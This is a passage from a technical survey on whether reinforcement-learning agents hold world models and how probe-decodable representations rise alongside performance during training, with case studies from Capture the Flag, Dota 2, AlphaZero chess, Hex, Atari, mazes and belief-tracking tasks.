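The proof uses either-or goals to find out how often an action in some state leads to a particular next state. The agent can press button a first and then try to get that outcome at most k times in 20 attempts, or press button b first and try to get it more than k times. The first button it presses shows which option is more likely to succeed. If its choice changes at around k = 7, the probability of that outcome is about 7/20, or 0.35.

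Goals with several steps are essential, because Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the transition probabilities can be recovered from an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next state. The requirement that the agent be competent at every goal seems to matter less in practice. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, their trained agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly as 1/√n, where n was the longest goal depth the agents handled well on average.

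Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act at random and cannot see the full state, provided that δ is below one half. In this setting, an optimal agent can move entirely at random after the first button press, so all its knowledge of the environment shows in one choice. The goals also refer to the true state, which the agent may not see, so it can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals refer to observations instead, Cifuentes notes, an agent may be optimal without knowing the underlying world at all. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) addresses agents that are competent at only some goals. Where an agent lacks competence, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same policy would still count as competent, so the policy alone is not enough to identify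 the true model.

Showing that a world model can be recovered from an agent's policy is much weaker than showing that the model is present at a given layer and used. The researcher's algorithm builds the model from the agent's answers to many different goals or alterations, so a giant table of correct answers would pass the test as well as a network that plans. *Math for AI safety* notes that the causal theorem also leaves open whether the agent represents the model internally. Richens and colleagues similarly write that they prove a world model exists in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)".

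*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) shows that if we start from complete ignorance about an environment with n states and m actions, learning which deterministic policy is optimal for a single reward function provides exactly n log₂ m bits about the environment. With 100 states and 4 actions, that is 200 bits, just enough to record one action for each state, so the policy carries information about the environment but could be nothing more than a list of actions.

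Probes and these theorems also concern different kinds of facts. A probe predicts something that varies between situations, such as the cue. The transition probabilities of a fixed environment do not vary, so a probe on the activations has nothing to predict, even if the weights depend on those probabilities in detail. Yamin and colleagues' theorem is closer to what a probe measures because their environments differ from episode to episode, and the agent has to store the difference in memory. But the theorem applies to the memory as a whole and does not guarantee that a linear probe on one layer will find the difference.

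### One update can improve many things

Two abilities may improve together even if neither depends on the other, because each update changes every layer. Suppose the cue is an arrow on a card that also shows a small number, which does not affect the reward. As training improves the network's vision so that it can tell the arrows apart, the number also becomes easier to decode. The number's representation curve then rises with the return, even though the policy never uses the number and erasing it would not change the return.

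If a general improvement in the network explains why both curves rise and level off together, the network's representation of quantities that don't affect the reward should improve on the same schedule as its representation of those that do. A researcher can test this by probing for several irrelevant quantities that are about as hard to extract as the relevant ones. If only the representation of the relevant quantities improves, general improvement is a poor explanation.

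Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) made such a comparison in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*. As their agents trained, the estimated information in memory about relevant hidden variables rose, while the information about irrelevant ones fell. This counts against the simplest common-cause explanation, in which training improves everything. However, the researchers measured each checkpoint on histories from its own play, so changes in behaviour may have contributed to these trends. Their estimate is also a lower bound computed by a second neural network, and part of any change may come from how close that network gets to the true value.

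Changing the training algorithm can also move both curves. Allchin compared A2C, a simple policy-gradient method, with the stronger PPO on a task where the agent steers a binary number towards a multiple of three. The agent earned 0.51 of the best achievable return with A2C and 0.96 with PPO. The state probe's margin over always guessing the most common state rose from 0.02 to 0.34. The training algorithm was therefore a cause of both improvements. This doesn't show whether the agent needed to track the state, because a better algorithm could raise the return by teaching the agent to do so.

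### A better agent has different experiences

Visitation effects can raise the representation curve along with the return. Suppose the corridor in the cue-and-arm task is long, and a sign near its end shows the cue again. An untrained agent wanders and often runs out of time, so only 20 per cent of its recorded steps are within sight of the sign. A trained agent walks quickly to the junction and waits there, which raises the share to 80 per cent. If a probe is always right near the sign and right half the time elsewhere, its overall accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.90, even though its accuracy in each place stays the same. The return also rises because the agent now reaches the junction in time.

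The swapped-controls experiment has the same structure. On the first visit to the fork, the agents had no evidence about the controls, and probes scored at chance. On later visits, after the agents had tried an arm, probes of the agents with memory scored between 0.97 and 1.00. A single score for all visits would therefore rise if an agent merely returned to the fork more often.

If the two curves rise together only because the agent visits different states as it improves, the representation curve should be flat when measured on a fixed dataset. It should still rise if the agent needs the representation to perform well, or if a common cause improves both.

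### Better behaviour can supply better training data

Changes in the agent's experience also affect what it learns next. An agent that begins to remember the cue earns reward more often, and each rewarded episode helps training strengthen the memory. In the swapped-controls task, the agent has no evidence about the controls to store until it tries an arm, and it gains little from trying one until it can store that evidence.

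A crude model shows what such feedback does to the curves. Let x be the quality of the representation and y the quality of behaviour, with

dx/dt = a·y and dy/dt = b·x.

Both then grow roughly in proportion to e^(√(ab)·t) until something limits them, so they accelerate together. Small early differences between training runs also grow, and some runs may rise quickly in both measures while others stay low in both.

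To test for feedback, an experimenter can train new networks on a fixed set of recorded episodes, so that improvements in behaviour no longer affect the data. In the model, this makes dx/dt constant, so the representation develops at a steady rate instead of accelerating. If the representation develops just as quickly as before, feedback was unimportant. Slower development is harder to interpret, because a network trained on recordings also can't act on its own mistaken choices and learn from the results.

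### Why the curves flatten

The simplest reason return levels off is that the agent has reached the maximum. In the cue-and-arm task, the maximum is 1. If the cue is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the maximum is 0.9, and better memory cannot raise it.

A representation curve also has an upper limit, because mutual information about a quantity cannot exceed that quantity's entropy. The entropy is 1 bit for a cue that is equally likely to be "left" or "right", and 0.47 bits for a cue that is "left" nine times out of ten. The probe may stop improving before reaching that limit if it is linear and the information is not linearly decodable, or if it has too few training examples.

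Training can also slow down, which affects both curves. Many researchers lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, during training. In most of his experiments, Allchin reduced it from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁵, so late updates were about a tenth as large for the same gradient. Continuing the run at a constant learning rate would show whether the schedule caused a plateau.

Updates shrink even at a constant learning rate once nearly every episode earns the same reward. If a single number z determines the probability of choosing the correct arm through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the expected return is p, and its slope with respect to z is p(1 − p). The slope is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.01 at p = 0.99. The same factor multiplies the training signal that passes back into the memory, so learning about the cue slows along with learning to choose.

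Reward differences can also be too small to learn from at the start of training, which leaves both curves flat at the bottom. In Allchin's parity task, the agent needs an even number of ones but controls only about half of the symbols. A single random symbol later on makes odd and even equally likely, whatever the agent did before. If the agent's later choices ignore everything since an early action, a bound on the average learning signal for that action halves with each step and falls to about a thousandth after ten. With A2C, the agent stayed at the level of random play and the state probe stayed at chance, even with five times the usual training. The same extra training raised both scores substantially on the multiples-of-three task. PPO reached about 80 per cent of the best achievable return on parity, so A2C's flat curves were not due to a limit of the task or the network. Allchin presents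 the weak learning signal as a possible explanation because he did not show that the trained agents meet the bound's assumptions.

Curves that flatten at the same checkpoint may do so for unrelated reasons. Suppose an agent remembers the cue perfectly but succeeds in only 90 per cent of episodes, because the experimenter makes it explore by picking an arm at random in 20 per cent of them. The representation curve has levelled off at the entropy of the cue, while the performance curve has levelled off because of the exploration. Turning exploration off would raise the return to 1 without changing the agent's memory.

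The activations can also keep changing after the return has stopped rising, because many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. For example, if training doubles the activation that stores the cue and halves the weights that read it, the agent acts exactly as before. Random variation in the training data can move a network among such settings indefinitely. As a result, a frozen probe may fail, while a refitted one keeps its score.

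Some of the later changes are more systematic. If the researcher tests the agent by always taking its most probable action, success reaches 100 per cent as soon as the agent slightly favours the correct arm for both cues. Training can then raise the probability of the correct arm from 0.51 to 0.99 and move the activations for the two cues further apart without changing the measured return. Where the value estimate shares these layers, its errors also keep changing the weights after the choice of arm is settled.

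## Game-playing and navigating agents followed through training

Several research groups have measured what a game-playing or navigating agent's activations contain at different points in training. In most cases, probes could decode more information about the task over roughly the same period that the agent improved at it. But the timing varied between the quantities probed, and few studies tested whether the agent used the information the probes found.

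### Lasting knowledge and passing tactics in Capture the Flag

In Capture the Flag, two teams try to take each other's flag and carry it back to their own base. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents to play a 3D version in pairs, on randomly generated maps (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). The agents saw only the screen image and the points they scored. After about 450,000 five-minute games, they won more often than strong human players.

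To measure what an agent represented, the researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?" They asked each question about five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which gave 200 features. At several checkpoints, they fitted a logistic regression, a linear probe, to predict each feature from the agent's recurrent state. They used data from 4.5 million game situations and computed each probe's AUC on held-out episodes. One baseline was an untrained agent.

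The average score over the 200 features and the agents' Elo rating both rose during training. Facts about the agent's own base became decodable first, followed by facts about the opponents' base and about picking up the flag. Facts about the teammate and about tagging opponents to send them back to their base became decodable later.

Part of this order may reflect changes in the reward. Winning alone was too rare a signal to learn from, so each agent also had an internal reward for each of 13 kinds of event. An agent that did badly against another copied the other's weights and internal rewards, sometimes with random changes. The internal reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large early in training and later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for the opponents capturing a flag doubled. Tagging may have become decodable late because its reward was small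 until then. The curves also do not show the gradual training of a single network, since an agent could improve suddenly by copying another's weights.

Jaderberg and colleagues point out that nobody trained the agents to answer the 200 questions. But the agents did have extra training tasks, one of which was to predict the next reward from three recent observations. Since the rewards came from events such as picking up a flag, recognising those events on the screen would directly help the network with this task.

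The most striking change was in how the agent represented whether its teammate was holding the flag. After about 45,000 games, a probe could decode this only by combining many units. By about 200,000 games, a single neuron carried it. A neuron counted as selective if a simple threshold rule applied to it was right on more than 97 per cent of the steps in 100 games. This standard is easy to meet for rare events, because a rule that always answers "no" would pass if the teammate held the flag 2 per cent of the time. Jaderberg and colleagues describe the neuron as active if and only if the teammate has the flag, which is a stronger result than the threshold requires. A linear probe on the whole recurrent state could miss the shift to a single neuron, because it can decode the fact at both checkpoints.

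The agents dropped some tactics as training went on and returned to others. A clustering algorithm sorted two-second pieces of recorded games into 32 kinds of behaviour. Waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear was common early on. Following a teammate became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. Defending the home base came back towards the end, when the penalty for an opposing capture had grown. The mix of behaviours was closest to that of human players after 200,000 games, less than halfway through training. A probe for "my teammate is nearby" could therefore keep its score long after the agent had stopped following its teammate.

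Decodable knowledge and playing strength thus rose together, but the study did not compare when each began to rise, and the researchers did not alter the activations to test whether the agents used that knowledge. They did test the effect of tagging accuracy. The agents hit 80 per cent of the opponents they tried to tag, compared with 48 per cent for humans. When the researchers discarded some of the agents' hits, lowering their accuracy to about 40 per cent, their chance of beating a team of scripted bots fell from 100 to 90 per cent. Some of the agents' strength therefore came from good aim rather than knowledge of the game.

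### Objectives a minute ahead in Dota 2

*Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) looked much further ahead than the Capture the Flag study, whose questions concerned the present and moments close to it. OpenAI Five, a system of five recurrent networks, plays Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's buildings over about 40 minutes. Its training algorithm passed learning signals back through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds of play. Attacks take much longer to prepare, so the researchers asked whether the networks' memory contained information about events a minute or more ahead.

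They trained decoders to predict two kinds of event from the memory: the team's own objectives, such as destroying a tower, and enemy objectives, meaning the loss of an allied building. The label at time t was

yₜ = max(γyₜ₊₁, xₜ), with γ = 1 − 1/900,

where xₜ is 1 if the event happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise. The label is therefore close to 1 just before a tower falls, about 0.6 one minute earlier and close to 0 when the event is far away. The training data arrived in slices of 34 seconds, too short to contain many of the events. At the end of each slice, the decoder's own prediction stood in for the unknown future.

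Raiman and colleagues fitted decoders at different points in training and tested them on 1,000 games of self-play. The F1 score for the team's own objectives peaked around version 10,000 of the network, while the score for enemy objectives kept improving until version 56,000, the last one tested. Decoders for later versions also gave correct predictions earlier, and the researchers report evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. The network stores each possible action as a list of numbers. The lists for actions with similar functions became more alike after about 5,000 steps, and their similarity levelled off at around 30,000.

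The difference may arise because the team's own objectives depend partly on what the networks are about to do, while the enemy's depend on players who are often out of sight. Learning to infer the intentions of hidden opponents may take longer. The games also changed as both sides improved in self-play, and a stronger enemy may make the team's own attacks harder to predict. The study does not plot playing strength over training, so readers cannot tell whether either kind of prediction improved in step with performance.

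It also gives weaker evidence about representation than the Capture the Flag probes do, because decoders with several layers can compute a forecast from the current position. The researchers compared decoding results across versions of the network, but not with results from the same kind of decoder given the raw observations. In a match against the world champions, for example, the decoder predicted an attack on a tower inside the enemy base, and the prediction vanished when an enemy player arrived to defend the tower. The networks may have dropped a plan, or the decoder's forecast may have changed because it read the defender's position from the memory.

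Raiman and colleagues also replayed a single recorded match through successive versions of the agent and decoded each version's estimate of its chance of winning. Early versions were less confident, and later ones came closer to the estimates of the network that had played the match. Using the same match for every version rules out differences caused by the game states each one encountered, although one match is very little data. They did not test whether the networks used any of the decoded information.

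### Chess concepts by training step and layer

A game with a long written theory offers many more concepts to probe for, and the program AlphaZero made chess an obvious choice. AlphaZero learns by playing against itself and combines a neural network with search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the game's result. A search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then explores possible continuations, guided by these outputs, and arrives at better move probabilities π. Training adjusts the network to reduce

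(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the actual result and the sum runs over all moves. The second term is smallest when p equals π, so the network learns to choose at once the moves that the search found by trying out continuations.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, followed the network through a million training steps. They took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that scores a position by adding up terms such as material, mobility and king safety. They also wrote 116 more specific concepts, such as whether a player can capture the enemy queen.

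For each concept, the researchers fitted a separate linear probe to each of the network's 20 layers at many checkpoints. Each layer has 16,384 activations, and a penalty on the probe's weights made it rely on only a few of them. The score was r² for graded concepts. For yes-or-no concepts it equalled recovery, which is 2 × accuracy − 1 on balanced data. They plotted the scores by training step and layer in what they call a what-when-where plot, which shows what concept is decodable, when in training and where in the network. They compared the scores with those of probes on the raw input and of probes trained to predict random numbers.

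All the positions came from human games and were the same for every checkpoint, so neither visitation effects nor changing labels can explain a rise. The concepts followed several different patterns:

| Concept | Probe score over training |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | Very low at first, rises after 16,000 steps, exceeds 0.75 from the tenth layer on by 64,000, level from 128,000 |
| Number of pieces on one side | High at all times and in every layer, including the raw input |
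| Material imbalance | Falls in the later layers after about 100,000 steps |
| Pawns on squares of the bishop's colour | Low throughout |

Scores for many other concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps. A second training run gave very similar plots. In well-trained networks, the scores for threats and for some measures of material peaked in an early layer and dropped sharply in later layers. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses this information in intermediate steps and then discards it or stores it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. A representation curve from the last layer alone would make it look as if the network had barely learned these concepts.

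An imperfect probe score can also mean that the network evaluates something differently from the people who defined the concept. The researchers examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score made its largest errors. In all 12 that it rated too favourably for White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish can leave such captures out of its score because its search will deal with them, but the AlphaZero network apparently takes them into account.

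The network's play changed over the same period. After 25,000 steps, it quickly came to favour the standard first moves. The combined probability of its four most common replies to the king's pawn opening rose from 20 per cent at the start to 80 per cent by about 60,000 steps. The researchers also predicted the network's value estimate v from six of Stockfish's concepts at each checkpoint, to see which ones it tracked. Material contributed to the prediction from about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000, when probes began to find many concepts in the activations.

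Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik reached a similar view before seeing these results. He studied 100 games from each of three pairings of checkpoints. In his judgement, the network at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 mainly because it valued material more accurately, and the network at 64,000 beat the one at 32,000 mainly because it assessed king safety better.

In matches between AlphaZero checkpoints that began from sharp, tactical openings, the version at 64,000 training steps was 365 Elo points stronger than the version at 32,000. The version at 128,000 was only 152 points stronger than the one at 64,000, despite twice as many additional steps. From quieter openings, the gaps were 343 and 123 points. Playing strength and the main concept scores therefore both rose quickly and then slowed over roughly the same period.

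The training schedule may explain part of the slowdown. The experimenters cut the learning rate to a tenth after 100,000 steps, shortly before many concept scores levelled off. McGrath and colleagues warn that when the rapid phase begins depends on training settings, such as how often self-play switches to the latest network.

These measurements are too coarse to establish whether the concepts or the better play came first. The study also did not test whether the agent uses the concepts, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may detect something that only correlates with the concept.

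### Teaching an earlier checkpoint

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, used earlier checkpoints of AlphaZero to look for chess ideas that it had learned late and that human players might not know. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. They searched these positions for concepts, defined as directions in activation space that separate the line of play AlphaZero chose from worse lines that its search had considered.

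To check whether a concept was more than a quirk of one position, they tried to teach it to an earlier checkpoint. The student was the latest checkpoint that agreed with the final network's preferred move on fewer than 20 per cent of the positions that exemplified the concept. This requirement removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts. They then trained the student to match the final network's move probabilities on some of the concept's positions, and counted how often the two agreed on the others.

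Students learned much more about a concept from examples of it than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, a student reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 epochs of self-play. Students also improved on random positions, but by less, so part of the gain was specific to the concept.

This is stronger evidence than two matching curves, because the experimenters changed an early network and its play improved in the predicted kind of position. However, they taught the student moves, not the concept's direction in activation space, so it may have learned to find those moves in some other way. The result also does not show how the original network learned them during self-play. Schut and colleagues tested more directly whether the finished network uses concepts, with themes that human players had already named. Pushing the activations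 towards a theme's direction could help AlphaZero solve more puzzles on that theme.

### Behaviour before representation in Hex

The clearest evidence that good behaviour can come first is from Hex, where Lovering and colleagues ran probes and behavioural tests on the same nine concepts. They examined 21 checkpoints of their main agent, an AlphaZero-style program with an eight-layer network that played on a 9-by-9 board. Seven of the concepts help a player judge whether pieces can be connected. They are the bridge, three larger patterns in the interior of the board, connections to the edge, and two kinds of ladder, in which one player keeps advancing along an edge and the other has to block every move. The other two, dead cells and captured cells, mark places where a move is wasted.

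The agent's Elo rating and the accuracy of the probes improved at about the same time. The agent was also given behavioural tests, which it began to pass about halfway through training, before probe accuracy had started to improve. Test performance and probe accuracy both levelled off near the end. The order in which they first improved may depend on the 5 per cent threshold used to define a first improvement.

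Their explanation is that search finds the good moves first and the network learns them later. By trying out continuations, search can discover that a reply wins even if the network doesn't represent the bridge. Training then pushes the network towards the search's choices, and the concept becomes decodable as the network learns to make those choices itself. In support of this, the complete agent began to pass the tests earlier than the network did when it chose moves without search. The order could have been different, because the value estimate might have taught the network to recognise the patterns before search used them.

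The behavioural tests examined the network and the search together, while the probes examined only the network, so the result does not show that an agent can act on information it does not have. Until the network had learned the concept, the search had to work out the right reply again on every move. The boards in the behavioural tests also suited the search, because each pattern was already connected to the edges and a few correct moves decided the game. An agent without search, such as the one in Capture the Flag, has no separate procedure that could find the right moves before its network learns the concept.

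The correct move's score started to rise well above the average for all moves before the agent began to choose that move, which complicates the order described above. The agent had evidently already learned something useful. Lovering and colleagues suspected that it was learning which cells are neighbours, because the network receives the board as a plain list with no geometry. They compared the first layer's weights for each cell and found that the weights for neighbouring cells became similar only about halfway through training. This was no earlier than the first improvements in behaviour, so it cannot explain the early rise in the score.

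At the end of training, the agent still made useless moves in 25 per cent of the tests for dead and captured cells. From one position where it was certain to win, it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. Probes for dead and captured cells also scored lower than probes for the other concepts, as one would expect if distinguishing such cells rarely affects the reward.

Unlike probes alone, the behavioural tests show that the agent can play the right reply, but they do not connect that reply to the representation. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check, for example, whether the agent misplays a bridge on the same boards where the network fails to recognise it.

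### What Atari agents look at

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) maps which parts of the screen affect an agent's output and compares these maps across several checkpoints of the same agents. The frames came from games played by fully trained agents, so the scenes stayed the same while the network changed. In Space Invaders, half-trained agents seemed to fire upwards without aiming, and the most influential region was the shield in front of their ship. Later the agents aimed at particular enemies. In Pong, the influence shifted slightly towards the ball. These findings describe example images, and there is no curve to compare with the agents' scores.

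*Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (2024) measures an agent's attention to each object on the Pong screen: the two paddles, the balls, the scores and the walls. The method traces the activity of the neurons that matter most for the chosen action back to the screen, and an object's attention is the share of that activity that comes from it. The researchers built three versions of Pong that look similar but reward different behaviour, and found that attention developed in the same phases in all three.

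*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports results for ten agents in each version of Pong, so its patterns are less likely to come from one lucky run. Attention to the agent's own paddle emerged late and coincided with improvements in performance. In a version with a distracting second ball, agents attended mostly to the ball that earned reward but never fully ignored the other.

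Attention in this sense is better evidence of what the agent uses than a probe's score is, because the calculation starts from the agent's chosen action. But it measures only which objects contribute to the output, not why. An agent could attend to its paddle to position it under the ball, or because the paddle's position reveals something else about the game. The persistent attention to the distracting ball also shows that an object can influence the network without helping it earn reward. To find out what an object's influence does, an experimenter would have to move or remove the object and watch how the agent responds.

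### One maze with several curves

A simpler environment makes it easier to separate different kinds of knowledge and skill. In *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk trained agents to find an invisible target at the end of a corridor. A pink wall blocked a shortcut usually in some training environments and only occasionally in others. When the wall was there, the agent had to go the long way round.

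The researchers tested each agent at 36 checkpoints, always from the same 50 starting positions, once with the shortcut open and once with it closed. Some agents took longer than others to begin finding the target reliably. To make the curves comparable, the researchers counted each agent's training from the point when its average episode length first fell below 180 of the 200 permitted steps.

All agents quickly learned the long route. They took longer to learn to use the shortcut, especially if they had rarely seen it open. Agents that found it open in only 10 per cent of training episodes used it about half the time by the end of training, while those that found it open in at least 30 per cent used it almost always. The study therefore has two performance curves, one for each route, and different representations followed each curve.

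The agents' representation of location became stable first. For each unit in the recurrent layer, the researchers mapped its average activity across the maze and measured how much it varied between nearby places. This variation dropped sharply as the agents learned the long route, then levelled off. Shortcut use kept improving long afterwards, so a stable code for location was not enough for the better strategy, though it may be necessary for basic navigation.

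Sensitivity to the pink wall changed less regularly. Liu and Borisyuk measured it by comparing each unit's activity map with the shortcut open and closed. In most agents it fell early in training, while the location code was forming, and then rose along with shortcut use. Agents that saw the wall more often lost less sensitivity at first, but agents that learned to use the shortcut eventually became more sensitive than they were. Liu and Borisyuk conclude that using a landmark strengthens its representation more than frequent exposure to it does. The agents' behaviour could also contribute to this score, because an agent that takes the shortcut reaches places in the corridor from a different direction, and its recurrent activity depends on where it has just been.

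A third measure concerned the route an agent was about to take. The researchers collected the activations from the area below the corridor and divided them into steps that came before the long route and steps that came before the shortcut. They then matched activations from the two groups in pairs so that the total distance was as small as possible, and calculated

W = (total distance over all pairs) / (N × D),

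where N is the number of pairs and D is the largest distance between any two activations. A larger W means that the network's activity differs more between the two routes, even at similar places in the maze.

W rose throughout training. In agents trained with the shortcut open in 80 per cent of episodes, it kept rising after shortcut use had levelled off at about 90 per cent. The rise could partly reflect what the agents saw, because a skilled agent takes the long route mainly when the pink wall is in view. However, W was still related to skill when Liu and Borisyuk used only episodes with an open shortcut, in which no agent saw the wall. They interpret the difference in activity as a representation of the planned route, but they did not test whether altering that activity would make an agent change course.

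### Rules that describe the policy

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* offers a way to follow a policy through behaviour alone, using logical rules built from conditions and actions that people have named in advance. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues applied the method to an agent at a road intersection, cooperating warehouse robots and a game with an adversary.

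Two distances measure how much the rules change between points in training. Syntactic distance measures how differently two sets of rules are written, and semantic distance measures how differently they describe the agent's choices. Both can reveal a change of strategy while the return stays flat. If the rules stopped changing while the return still rose, the later gains would have to come from something the rules leave out, such as better timing. Neither is calculated from the network's activations, which may still be changing after the rules have stopped changing.

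## Tasks in which the correct internal state is known

In some small tasks where the agent sees only part of the situation, researchers can calculate what a perfect agent would keep track of at every step, and often the best achievable return as well. With both, they can compare the agent's representation and its performance at each checkpoint with a known optimum. In chess, nobody knows in advance which concepts a good network should represent, so researchers probed AlphaZero for concepts that people had already named.

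### Beliefs and sufficient statistics

In the Tiger task, a treasure lies behind one of two doors and a tiger behind the other. The agent receives a reward of 10 for opening the treasure's door and −100 for opening the tiger's. It can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and a noisy hint about where the tiger is. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) compares trained networks with ideal agents on this and other tasks.

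Suppose hints are right 85 per cent of the time and the first one indicates that the tiger is on the left. The probability that it is there rises from 0.5 to 0.85. Opening the right-hand door would earn 10 × 0.85 − 100 × 0.15 = −6.5 on average, so the agent should listen again. If the second hint agrees with the first, the probability rises to 0.97, and opening the right-hand door earns 6.7 on average.

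These probabilities are the agent's belief. After action a and observation o, the new belief in each hidden state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Z.

The sum predicts the environment's next state using T, the probability of moving from each state s to s′. The factor O is the probability of the observation if s′ is the true state, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If the tiger stays put, the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged. If it has a one-in-ten chance of switching doors between hints, the old belief of 0.85 first falls to 0.78, and the second hint raises it only to 0.95.

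A summary of the history is a sufficient statistic for control if an agent that keeps only the summary can achieve as high an expected return as one that remembers everything. The belief is such a summary because the future depends only on the present hidden state and future actions. The expected return of any plan is therefore the average of its expected returns from each possible state, weighted by the belief, so two histories that produce the same belief give every plan the same expected return. The agent can also discard the history as it goes, since updating the belief requires only the old belief, the last action and the new observation. If the tiger stays put, for example, the hints "left, right, left" produce the same belief as a single "left", and a perfect agent can treat them alike.

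The belief is sufficient for any reward in an environment, so it may contain more information than a particular reward requires. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) argues that a recurrent policy needs only the part of the belief that determines the best action. It identifies this part with the gradient of the value function, which describes how the expected return changes with the hidden state. A probe could therefore recover the full belief poorly even from an agent that performs perfectly.

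### Recurrent Q-learning in a maze

Lambrechts and colleagues tracked recurrent networks through training on tasks where they could calculate or approximate the correct belief. In their T-Maze, the agent walks 50 steps along a corridor to a junction, where the treasure lies either up or down. The first observation shows which direction is correct. The agent receives a reward of 4 for finding the treasure and −0.1 for bumping into a wall, with a discount factor of 0.98.

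The agents learned by Q-learning. The network estimates Q, the return to expect after each possible action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Training moves the estimate for the chosen action towards

r + γ max Q(next),

the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action at the next step.

At intervals during training, the researchers measured the return and estimated the mutual information between the network's hidden state h and the belief b. To do this, they trained a second network, F, to give high scores to real pairs of h and b and low scores to shuffled pairs. Its scores give a lower bound:

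I(h; b) ≥ mean of F over real pairs − ln(mean of exp(F) over shuffled pairs).

Dividing by ln 2 converts the result to bits. Unlike a linear probe, this method can detect information in any form that the second network learns to decode.

The return and the information rose together, with a linear correlation of 0.82 across all checkpoints. Their rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values, was 0.64. No network with less than about 5 bits of information earned the best return.

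The maze has two layouts with 51 cells before the treasure in each, which makes 102 states, and a perfect observer always knows the current one. An agent that walks straight to the treasure visits them all equally often, so the entropy of the belief is log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits, the most an agent could reach. The best agents reached an estimated 6.5 bits, so the lower bound was nearly tight. In a maze twice as long, they reached about 7.0 of a possible 7.66 bits, and the best return again required at least 5 bits.

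### Layout and position

The agent needs to remember only one bit to act perfectly in this maze, as in the cue-and-arm task, so the 5-bit threshold is not an information requirement. The agent observes "up" or "down" in the first cell, "corridor" in every cell between that cell and the junction, and "junction" at the end. It can go right whenever it sees "corridor" and turn according to the layout when it sees "junction".

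The other 5.67 bits, log₂ 51, specify the agent's position, which affects the Q-values but not the best action. The treasure's discounted value is 4 at the junction and 4 × 0.98⁵⁰, or about 1.46, at the start. Training a network to predict these values therefore encourages it to count steps. An agent trained in another way might earn the same return with much less information about its position.

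The total also doesn't show whether the agent has the one bit it needs. A network that encoded its position exactly but nothing about the layout would have 5.67 bits, which is above the threshold, and would find the treasure only half the time. Separate estimates for layout and position would be much more informative than their sum.

The threshold may be partly due to which states the agent visits. An agent that never gets past the tenth cell visits at most 20 states, so the entropy of its belief is at most 4.3 bits. It would fall below the threshold even with a perfect memory, and it would also never find the treasure. To check how much their results depended on the agent's behaviour, Lambrechts and colleagues repeated the measurement on one type of network, the GRU, with random moves mixed into its play. At the extreme, every move was random, so all checkpoints faced the same distribution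 of histories. The information still rose during training, although it was lower when play was more random. Changes in where the agent went therefore can't explain the whole rise.

### Correlations for each type of network

The researchers also trained agents on the Mountain Hike, in which an agent crosses hilly terrain and observes only a noisy reading of its altitude. Its reward at each step is its altitude relative to the summit, which is always negative, so it should reach the summit quickly and keep to the ridges. Because its position is continuous, the exact belief is intractable. The researchers approximated it with a particle filter, which keeps a collection of possible positions, moves them after each action, and resamples them according to how well they fit the new observation. The linear correlation between information and return was 0.59, and the rank correlation was 0.30.

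These coefficients pool all the checkpoints of five types of recurrent network, with four training runs of each. The separate coefficients vary considerably:

| Network | T-Maze, linear | T-Maze, rank | Mountain Hike, linear | Mountain Hike, rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pooled | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| LSTM | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| GRU | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| BRC | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
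| nBRC | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| MGU | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.26 |

In the T-Maze, the nBRC has the highest linear correlation and the lowest rank correlation, probably because it learned the task well and many of its checkpoints earned almost the same return. The large difference between early and late checkpoints keeps the linear correlation high, while small fluctuations among the late ones change their order and lower the rank correlation. The LSTM, which had difficulty with this maze, has the highest rank correlation.

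Pooling the networks can also mix differences between types of network with changes during training. In a harder version of the Mountain Hike, the agent doesn't know which way it is facing at the start. The pooled linear correlation in this version was 0.60, but within four of the five networks it was between 0.30 and 0.45. Some of the pooled correlation probably arose because certain types of network were better at both remembering and hiking.

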